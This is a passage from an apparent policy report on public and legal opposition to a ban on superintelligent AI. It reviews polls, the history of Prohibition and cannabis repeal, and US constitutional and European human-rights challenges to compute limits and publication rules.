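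The wording of the laws gives both sides some support, but the cases likely to arise favour the critics. States rarely try to stop residents from owning a computer, while local governments regularly decide whether a company may build a data centre. The laws could matter more to individuals if a ban's limit on chips ever fell low enough to cover home computers. Courts would then have to decide whether the right has any force against the ban.

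### Open models, cures and excluded countries

Open-source developers want to publish their own models and modify other people's. In 2024 they organised quickly against SB 1047, a California safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version required developers to be able to shut down their models, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. Researchers and start-ups objected that the bill would stop companies from releasing weights. The sponsor changed it to exempt copies outside the developer's control, but opposition continued. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them. A ban that covered the release of weights would threaten open-source developers far more directly than SB 1047 did.

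Patients may have the most sympathetic case for access. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 83 percent of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, which the survey described as matching skilled human experts. For superhuman AI, 58 percent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason.

A dying person can also rationally accept a risk that others would refuse. Suppose that a patient has a 10 percent chance of surviving the next five years. Suppose too that a superintelligence built now would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise would raise the patient's chance of survival to 60 percent. The patient's chance with the superintelligence is

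0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48,

nearly five times as high as without it. A healthy 30-year-old, who has about a 99 percent chance of surviving five years anyway, would see it fall to about 80 percent. The two could agree about every fact and still disagree about the ban. The numbers are invented, and the difficulty for the patient's argument is that nobody can take this gamble alone, as a person can with an experimental drug.

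Patients have changed drug laws before. AIDS activists in the late 1980s won earlier access to experimental treatments. From 2014, the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, promoted state "right to try" laws that let dying patients take drugs regulators had not approved. About 40 states adopted them before Congress passed a federal version in 2018. Supporters of a right to compute are taking a similar approach, with a model bill that states can copy, but they have no equally sympathetic group to testify before a committee.

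Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, extend the patients' argument to everybody, since everyone ages. Accelerationists often add that slowing AI would lead to deaths. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. This argument assumes people could control the AI. It is much more persuasive against a ban on medical AI, which the MIRI draft partly exempts.

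Countries outside the leading coalition would have a different complaint. If the United States and China froze AI at its present level, they would keep most of the chips and the best models, while everyone else would have to accept inspectors. Among US adults, 51 percent already expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7 percent expect it to narrow the gap (Pew Research Center, 2026).

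Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy, while the countries that already have weapons promise to negotiate disarmament. Most of the world accepted this bargain, but India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. A similar bargain over AI would need to offer excluded countries enough computing to be attractive without giving them the means to train a forbidden model. Giving them remote use of supervised data centres would be safer than shipping them chips, but it would leave them dependent on whoever ran the centres.

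### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and say a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

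The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Amodei had acknowledged the legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let the companies discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

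This lawsuit is limited evidence of opposition to a ban, because the subscribers do not object if a company slows down by itself or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through private agreements. Companies that obeyed a ban passed by Congress would not be making a private agreement, so the main objection would not apply. However, the case does show that some customers will treat slower progress as a loss, and that lawyers can gather them into a class.

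### What the public says about a ban

The campaign for a ban has well-known backers and, in several polls, majority public support. The Future of Life Institute published a survey by Bryson Gillette three days before releasing its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as far exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". 64 percent then chose either never developing it or waiting until it was proven safe and controllable, but only 30 percent chose never, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

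Other polls also found broad opposition. In Britain, 60 percent of respondents to a YouGov survey favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI (Slashdot, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 2025). In the United States, 58 percent of registered voters polled by Bryson Gillette in September 2026 opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

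Support for a ban falls when pollsters offer something between a ban and no rules. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, put three pairs of policies to about 1,000 likely voters. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a ban on any AI more powerful than existing systems until research proved it safe. The alternatives were no regulation, or compulsory safeguards against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI escaping human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a September survey that offered four options for the pace of AI development, including stopping and slowing down. The table compares the wording.

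| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, on YouGov, February 2025 | A ban on "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI, wait for proof of safety, or go ahead | 30% never; about 34% wait |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or compulsory safeguards | 21% ban; 66% safeguards |
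| Mousicos, on Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four speeds, including a stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% stop; 47% slow down |

Wording can change the result even among the same respondents. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. When the choice was between compulsory safeguards and a ban on every model more powerful than today's, only 21 percent chose the ban. That ban was broader than the first proposal, and people tend to agree with a reasonable statement when they see no alternative. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute interprets the results as more a rejection of an unregulated industry than a call for prohibition.

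In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 percent supported both. A politician could accurately cite the poll in support of either policy.

The polls suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down and want the government to keep AI under human control, while perhaps a fifth to a third would stop development when offered a milder choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The questions in the table don't mention prison, chip inspections or limits on research, so the answers reveal little about how long people would tolerate enforcement.

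Trump's main argument for speed, competition with China, does not seem to persuade most people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a poll in which about eight in ten adults considered it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

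Campaigners for a ban may also find allies among opponents of data centres, who have already won many local fights. But many of these opponents object to noise, water use and electricity bills, and a ban on superintelligence may not satisfy them because data centres would still run existing models.

### How prohibitions end

Public support for a prohibition can disappear quickly. The US repeal of Prohibition took effect in December 1933. In 1930, a senator who had helped write the Prohibition amendment had joked that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Repeal had seemed impossible because any 13 states could block it.

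Support for repealing Prohibition grew as the law visibly failed. The Depression cut federal income tax receipts by more than half, and legal alcohol offered jobs and revenue. Rich opponents funded the campaign, including the industrialist Pierre du Pont, who hoped a beer tax might replace the income tax. The movement also gained respectable supporters such as Pauline Sabin, a Republican who had once favoured Prohibition. In 1929 she founded a women's organisation for repeal that claimed more than a million members within a few years. Voters then elected a president and Congress who had promised repeal.

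Cannabis legalisation took much longer. In Gallup's polls, support among Americans rose from 12 percent in 1969 to 50 percent in 2011 and 70 percent in 2023. California allowed medical use in 1996, which presented the drug as a medicine. Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use in 2012, and 24 states had done so by the end of 2023, although federal law still prohibited it. Campaigners could win in one state, show that disaster had not followed, and move to the next.

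In both cases, millions of people knew the banned product firsthand and thought the law did more harm than the product did. Opponents could also point to tax revenue and to people punished for minor offences. A ban on superintelligence would differ because nobody would have used a superintelligence. But if the ban worked, voters would not see any disaster. After ten quiet years, some would conclude that the danger had been imaginary, and there would be no safe way to prove them wrong.

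A state-by-state campaign would be less useful against a federal ban on superintelligence than it was against the cannabis laws. State and local police had made nearly all cannabis arrests, so federal agents could not replace them when states stopped enforcing those laws. Frontier training still takes place in a small number of very large buildings, which a federal agency could inspect with little local help. If training became cheap enough to do at thousands of small sites, the agency would need local police much more, and a state with a strong right to compute might refuse to provide them.

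Repeal would also be harder to reverse. If a country legalises alcohol and regrets it, it can restrict alcohol again. It might never be able to undo the lifting of a ban on superintelligence, so opponents need to win only once. Suppose that each new Congress has a 5 percent chance of repealing the ban. The chance that the ban survives ten Congresses, or 20 years, is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

which leaves a 40 percent chance of repeal. The 5 percent figure is invented and could be far too low after a recession or if China appeared to be cheating.

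### Would access to existing AI be enough?

A government could try to weaken the opposition by guaranteeing access to existing AI. The MIRI draft already allows most people to keep using it. A more generous offer might include cheap rented computing, new medical models and a share of the revenue from AI companies. The table gives a rough forecast of how various groups would respond.

| Group | What they mainly want | Would access to existing AI satisfy them? |
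|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Useful services | Mostly, unless better models appear elsewhere |
| Businesses that use AI | Cheap models they can customise | Partly |
| Open-source developers | Freedom to publish and modify models | Only if they can still release new ones |
| Patients | Cures | Partly, if medical AI keeps improving |
| Frontier AI companies and their investors | Growth from better models | Very little |
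| Transhumanists and accelerationists | Superintelligence or the fastest possible progress | Hardly at all |
| Countries outside the coalition | Equal treatment and a share of the benefits | Possibly, on generous terms |

If this is right, access would satisfy the largest groups but not the most determined and best-funded ones. That would still help, because repeal campaigns need votes as well as money, and accelerationists would have few allies if the ban took away nothing most voters used.

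The polling evidence for this is indirect. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no local data centres and data centres with no AI rules, 57 percent chose none. When the alternative was data centres subject to AI safeguards, 38 percent chose none and 47 percent accepted the regulated ones. Many people who support a ban would evidently settle for controlled access. A law that banned superintelligence but kept existing models legal to use might therefore attract some of the voters who prefer safeguards. But opponents of the ban could appeal to the same preference by proposing a licensed, supervised route to superintelligence, which might seem a reasonable compromise to anyone who doubts that the danger is extreme.

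Past concessions have not always ended demands for more. Congress legalised weak beer in April 1933, and the states completed repeal eight months later, though supporters of Prohibition had already lost the 1932 election. Medical cannabis created legal growers, shops and customers in Colorado and Washington years before those states legalised recreational use. Companies that sold permitted AI would similarly have money, customers and a reason to ask regulators for slightly higher limits each year.

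Public demand for access would depend largely on whether anyone else had a better model. People tend to accept a limit more readily when it applies to everyone. A five-year-old model would seem adequate if it were still the best in the world, but much worse if a foreign company sold a better one or if soldiers and intelligence officers used one that the public could not. If a ban covered only private development, people would almost certainly resent the government's own models.

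## Testing a ban against constitutional rights

Opponents who cannot repeal a ban can ask a judge to strike it down, and anyone charged under it can raise the same objections as a defence. The main bills are American, so most of these cases would be decided under the US Constitution. American judges generally use one of three tests, depending on which right a law affects.

| Test | When judges use it | What the law needs in order to survive |
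|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary economic and safety laws | Any conceivable legitimate reason |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Laws that limit speech regardless of its content | An important aim, without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that single out speech for its content | A compelling aim and narrow tailoring |

The choice of test often decides the case. Under rational basis review, a judge may uphold a law for a reason the legislature never considered, which *The Right to Compute*, an essay in favour of Montana's Act, criticises. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). A ban on superintelligence would easily pass the rational basis test, so a challenger would first have to show that it restricts a specially protected right. Free speech is the most promising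 candidate.

### When computer code counts as speech

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to explain their ideas precisely. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled on it. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though people still cite it for the slogan "code is speech".

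In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. It left a lower court to decide whether the government could still restrict the code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs could be speech between programmers but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did to a DVD.

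A ruling in February 2026 made it harder to win claims that code is protected speech. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents the files for 3D-printing a gun, and Defense Distributed, the group that had published files for a plastic pistol, sued. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a federal appeals court decision, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Krause wrote that robbing a bank may teach others how to do it, but that does not make the robbery protected speech. Judges must now ask what kind of code it is, who uses it to communicate with whom, and for what purpose. The group lost because it had not explained what its files expressed.

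Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without any further sign of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices have never ruled on whether software is speech, so a decision to hear the case could matter a great deal to anyone challenging an AI ban.

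### A ban on building

Training a frontier model looks more like operating machinery than speaking. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not the weights. Scher also helped write the MIRI draft agreement, so he has an interest in showing that restrictions could survive in court.

The best reply is that developers express values in how they train a model. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as pure speech, even though a business sold them. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, applies that decision to Anthropic, whose employees write a constitution of values and train its Claude models to follow it. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, compares the choice of training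 data and guardrails to a publisher's editorial choices. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, so a ban might violate the rights of a model's users as well as those of its maker.

Courts have not resolved whether a model's answers are speech. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) thinks many of them are. He notes that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide, and that the parties later settled.

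Even if the answers are speech, a limit on the size of training runs does not favour one message over another. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article from 2023, compares this to a city limiting the volume of outdoor music, which it may do as long as it doesn't single out one genre. The article also gives the counterargument that, since these models mainly produce text, images and music, a cap on computation may in practice be a cap on expression. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983 on similar grounds. However, that tax singled out the press, while a computation limit would apply equally to a chatbot and a weather model.

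A judge would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and the government would probably win. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court used that test to uphold a law that would close an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about national security. A law that stops companies from training new models would silence far fewer current speakers.

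Careless drafting could lose this advantage. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid some models because they can deceive people or help design weapons, and testers would have to judge those abilities largely from what a model writes. Mark and Scher warn that a court might see such tests as restrictions on content and apply strict scrutiny. A limit based only on the number of operations avoids the problem, although an exemption for medical models might bring some of it back.

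Disclosure requirements for developers raise a separate free-speech issue. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that in March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law but thought xAI might eventually win, and that xAI has appealed. Courts have been more hostile to laws that make companies give opinions about contested risks. A ban could safely require a company to report how many chips it owns, but an order to explain publicly how its model might destroy humanity would be much easier to challenge.

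### A ban on publishing

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine, since even a skilled engineer cannot read their meaning. He allows for exceptions. The government could not justify banning a video game on the grounds that nobody can read its machine code, and cutting people off from a model might likewise violate their right to use it. But most people use AI through online services and do not need the weights. Someone might also release weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if its aim was important and unrelated to suppressing the protest, and if the ban restricted no more speech than necessary.

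The imaginary researcher who publishes a method for training models with a tenth of the computation has a much stronger defence than the start-up that trains one. Her paper consists of words, equations and readable code, and the government would be restricting it because of its ideas. An order against publishing it would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that, to justify such an order, publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

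The government met that standard once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, even though its author had no access to classified documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. But a newspaper soon published similar information, the government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on the order.

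A prosecutor could argue that instructions for building superintelligence are even more dangerous than instructions for building a bomb, but this would be hard to prove because nobody has seen a superintelligence. What a hydrogen bomb could do was already known in 1979. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Most papers on training methods would also be several steps away from any catastrophe, which makes it hard to call the damage immediate.

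A licensing system for releasing models would be easier to defend than a general ban on publishing research. To satisfy the courts, the system would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge for developers who were refused. The government would have to justify each refusal. The government could also impose secrecy by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review, and the government could ask staff at its own laboratories to sign similar agreements.

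The publication rules in the MIRI draft are therefore the part of a ban that an American court is most likely to strike down. Putting them in a treaty would not prevent that, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

### Could AI be an "arm"?

The Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court said that this right extends to bearable weapons that did not exist when the amendment was written. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, argues that the Second Amendment suits AI better than the First does because the Second rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be widely held. In *The Right to Bear Technology*, Boyle (2025), an investor, connects Silicon Valley's success to the Second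 Amendment, but her argument is cultural, and she concedes that the Constitution does not directly protect most technology.

Lawyers and scholars have made narrower claims about weapons that use computers. In *The Second Amendment and Cyber Weapons*, Kallberg (2019) asks whether Americans may own military-grade hacking tools, and notes that many have peaceful uses, which weakens the case for banning them. In *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, Terzian argues that robotic weapons could come to count as arms, and that *Heller* doesn't require an arm to be handheld. That would help someone argue in court that a data centre is an arm, even though it is too large to carry. The model's weights, however, could fit on a portable drive.

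These arguments would probably fail. A model that writes software and answers questions is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, even though some people misuse it. Even if a defendant persuaded the court that his system was a weapon, *Heller* lets governments ban weapons that are "dangerous and unusual", and a machine that could overthrow the government is plainly both. The test from *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) would also apply, but only if AI counted as an arm. It requires a gun law to resemble the country's historical regulations, and a judge might struggle to find an eighteenth-century equivalent of a computation limit.

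A challenger must also show that the ban has stopped them from doing something. In the New Jersey case, the judges dismissed the Second Amendment claim because nobody had said they tried to print a gun and could not. A think tank that merely dislikes a computation limit would have the same problem, so the most likely challenger is a company with chips and a training run ready to start.

### Seized and idle chips

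The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it had required them to hand over to keep prices up. Chips are personal property too, so if the government took 100,000 H100s for its own laboratory, it would owe the owner their market value, or about $3 billion at 2025 prices. A ban on private development that let the state keep building would therefore be expensive if the state took the companies' hardware.

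Owners would have a weaker claim to compensation if the government only forbade them to use the chips for training. *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) concerned a brewery that lost about three-quarters of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the state had only prohibited a use it considered harmful and had not taken the building. Most AI chips would keep some value under a ban, since their owners could run existing models on them.

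Some of the MIRI rules fall between these two cases. If an owner had to move 500 chips to a larger site and use them remotely, he would argue that the government had physically taken them, and the government would answer that it had only regulated where they could operate. An order to keep chips off permanently could also be hard to distinguish from a seizure, although the Supreme Court has said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulations may make it worthless.

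Whether the government would owe compensation for model weights is less certain. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a company might seek compensation for a model that officials destroyed. The government would reply that nobody has a right to keep a dangerous object. That argument would be more persuasive for a superintelligence than for a chatbot that was legal until the ban. Congress could avoid years of litigation by voluntarily paying for chips and existing models.

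### Searching data centres and homes

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search a building for evidence of a crime, and to get one they must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the evidence is there. In the earlier example of one illegal site among 30,000, a site flagged by one test had about a 1 in 330 chance of being the illegal one, which is far too low. A site flagged by both tests had about a 1 in 5 chance, which might be enough alongside other evidence, such as a tip-off or a missing shipment of chips.

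Inspectors have more freedom at businesses. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) requires a warrant for ordinary workplace inspections, but an agency can get one by showing that it chose the site under a neutral plan. Inspectors need no warrant in closely regulated industries, but the Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a vehicle junkyard. Congress could try to add large data centres, which are reasonably comparable to mines because both would be inspected to prevent disasters. Until the courts agreed, it would be safer to make inspection a condition of a training licence and to have warrants ready for owners who refused.

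Whether officials need a warrant to observe a site from outside depends largely on whether it is a business or a home. The Supreme Court decided in 1986 that environmental officials needed no warrant to photograph a chemical plant from the air, so they could probably examine a data centre's cooling towers by satellite. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that agents had conducted a search requiring a warrant when they used a thermal camera to detect heat from cannabis-growing lamps in a house. Heat is also the main outward sign of a hidden cluster, so police could not scan a neighbourhood's garages for AI chips without a warrant. The law on electricity records is less clear. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that a city's collection of detailed smart-meter data was a search, but a reasonable one, partly because the city was not using the data to prosecute anyone.

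A compulsory register of chips could also conflict with the right against self-incrimination. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered gun because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Someone who already owned an illegal cluster could use the same defence, but a company could not, because the right belongs only to individuals. Congress solved the problem for guns by barring the use of the registration as evidence against the owner, and it could do the same for chips.

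The Fourth Amendment would therefore protect a hobbyist at home much more than a company, which is roughly what most supporters of a ban intend. But if better methods made home computers dangerous, the police would need individual suspicion for each house they searched, and a rule requiring every home computer to report its owner's activity would face very serious constitutional objections.

### A limit of 10²⁴ under strict scrutiny

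Suppose Congress makes it a crime, with no exceptions, to train any AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. A start-up sues because it wants to train a chatbot with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about half of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Suppose it also persuades the judge to apply strict scrutiny, although intermediate scrutiny is more likely.

The government must first show a compelling interest. Preventing human extinction qualifies, but the start-up will say that the danger is imaginary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because psychologists disagreed about whether the games caused harm. The Court said that the state bore the risk of that uncertainty and that ambiguous proof was not enough. Experts disagree at least as much about whether superintelligence is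 dangerous.

The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by teaching them to settle disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that the teaching would lead to an attack. Mark and Scher infer that the government's interest in preventing a future harm can be compelling even if the harm is speculative. They think judges would more readily accept the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons than the danger that humans might lose control of it.

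The size of the possible harm also matters. A one in a thousand chance of killing all 340 million Americans means 340,000 expected deaths, far more than anyone could attribute to video games. But a judge would ask where the one in a thousand came from. Congress could strengthen the case by holding hearings, recording evidence of dangerous behaviour in existing models and explaining why it believed some experts over others. With such a record, the government would probably win on this point.

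Narrow tailoring would be harder to show. Dozens of existing models exceed the limit, and people have used many of them without disaster. The start-up's chatbot would be weaker than models that anyone can already download. The law would therefore forbid much training that is probably harmless. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes computation as a simple but imprecise guide to risk, useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. That supports using a limit to require tests more than using it to impose prison sentences.

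The start-up could also propose a less restrictive rule. If today's largest models, at about 10²⁶ operations, are tolerably safe, Congress could set the limit there and cut it to a third each year to allow for better methods. The limit would take ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years, to fall to 10²⁴, so a ban that starts at 10²⁴ would prohibit today's ordinary training runs about four years too early.

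The government has a good answer, because a narrower rule counts against the ban only if it would work about as well. If methods improved 60-fold a year instead, the same fall would take only about 13 months. A limit that turned out to be too high might be impossible to correct. Still, a judge would ask why Congress did not at least allow runs above 10²⁴ after a safety review. The James Madison Institute would go further and punish only harmful conduct, such as fraud, without restricting the tools. That approach works well for fraud but poorly for irreversible harm.

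The law's gaps could also count against it. If Congress banned private training but let a federal laboratory exceed the limit, the start-up would argue that the government does not really believe such systems are uncontrollable. Better security at the laboratory would not answer that argument. A ban that applied to everyone, including the government, would be easier to defend.

A flat criminal limit of 10²⁴ would probably fail strict scrutiny, but national-security laws sometimes survive it, and a lower court upheld the TikTok law on the assumption that strict scrutiny applied. The limit would have a much better chance if the law let officials approve safe runs above it, required them to decide quickly and exempted models with no plausible route to superintelligence. Even the flat limit would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

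### Montana's Act and a federal ban

Under Montana's Act, the start-up wouldn't need the argument about speech, because the Act's test covers any restriction on lawful computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), the Act's central provision, requires restrictions to be "demonstrably necessary", which suggests that officials would have to produce evidence, not merely a plausible theory. The Act doesn't say how much evidence is enough, and no court appears to have decided.

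If a Montana county adopted the 10²⁴ limit, it would almost certainly lose in court. The start-up could move its training run to Idaho or rent chips in Texas, so the county's rule would do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence and would be hard to call necessary. If the county argued that training above the limit was no longer a lawful purpose, a judge would probably reject the argument, because the Act would protect nothing if a local government could escape it by declaring an activity unlawful.

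The Montana legislature could override the Act with an ordinary law, but it could not override the state constitution that way. According to the Act's preamble, the constitution's guarantees of property and free expression already include a right to compute. Judges do not have to accept this reading, but if they did, even a ban passed by the legislature would have to comply with that right. A state ban therefore has to comply with the state's constitution, any right-to-compute law still in force, and the US Constitution.

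State rules would not limit a valid federal ban, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law override conflicting state law, including state constitutions. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid two Californians from using home-grown cannabis for medical purposes, even though their state allowed it, because home-grown cannabis could affect the national market. The same reasoning would cover AI chips and models, which have a larger national market. The New Hampshire Legislature's failed bill, *An Act relative to the right to compute* (2026), specified that it did not displace federal law. However, the federal government could not order state police to enforce its ban, under a 1997 Supreme Court ruling about background checks for gun buyers.

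The federal law also has to be valid, and an order from the executive branch may not be. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, and the company responded by withdrawing them for everyone. A customer sued 11 days after the order. The department had relied on export rules, a legal basis that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called novel and uncertain because users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. Mark and Scher expect courts to require clear authority from Congress for a major restriction on AI, so a ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose would be much safer as a statute than as a presidential order.

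### Europe and the right to science

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain. For most of the rights a ban would affect, its judges ask whether the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as public safety, and is proportionate to that aim. They do not sort laws into levels of scrutiny as American courts do. They also give national governments some freedom to reach different answers, particularly where there is no European consensus.

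This approach would probably favour a ban on building superintelligence. After Britain outlawed most handguns in 1997, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a firearms distributor that had lost much of its business. The right to life may also support regulation. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found that Turkey had violated that right by ignoring warnings about a rubbish tip, where a methane explosion killed 39 people. The case offers less support for regulating superintelligence, because the danger at the tip was well understood.

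A ban on publishing research would again be harder to justify, since the convention protects scientific expression. Whether it protects a model's output is less clear. In June, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and described the text as the result of an algorithm, not the expression of someone's conviction, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. If other courts agreed, developers would find it harder to argue that a limit on training suppresses speech.

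Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and requires governments to respect the freedom that research needs. Opponents of a ban could cite it on behalf of patients or of countries with few AI chips. But governments may limit the right by law to promote the general welfare. The UN committee that interprets the covenant expects restrictions to be proportionate, and has endorsed precaution where research might cause unacceptable harm and the science is uncertain. A government relying on precaution would have a stronger case if it kept medical AI available and shared the benefits of existing models with poorer countries.

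The covenant has little practical force where the most advanced models are built. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so an American developer could not use it to overturn a ban. China ratified it in 2001 but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee.

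## Keeping the enforcing institutions effective and accountable

If a ban survives in court, officials will have to enforce it, perhaps for decades. Companies, voters and foreign governments might pressure them until they stop. Officials might also gain so much power that nobody could restrain them. Rules that restrain officials usually slow them down too, and a slow agency could miss a training run that takes only a few days.

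### Who would hold the power

Sanders and Casar would give most of the power to a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to send it their plans before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing the model to the public, Roll Call reports. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would also need a charter from the department, according to Stan. A board of experts would advise the department, but Sanders and Casar's summary gives the board no power to overrule it.

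Congress could cut the department's budget or rewrite the law, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. But the president would have the most influence, because the president would choose the secretary, with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss the secretary at will. This is awkward for a ban because the current president regards AI as a race, and a secretary who shared his view could approve almost any model short of superintelligence.

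The bill's temporary pause has a similar weakness because it lasts until the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who disliked the pause could quickly appoint people who would write lax rules, while one who liked it could leave senior posts empty for years. Congress could limit both by putting deadlines and minimum standards in the law. It could also create an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, but the Supreme Court has been expanding the president's power to dismiss such officials.

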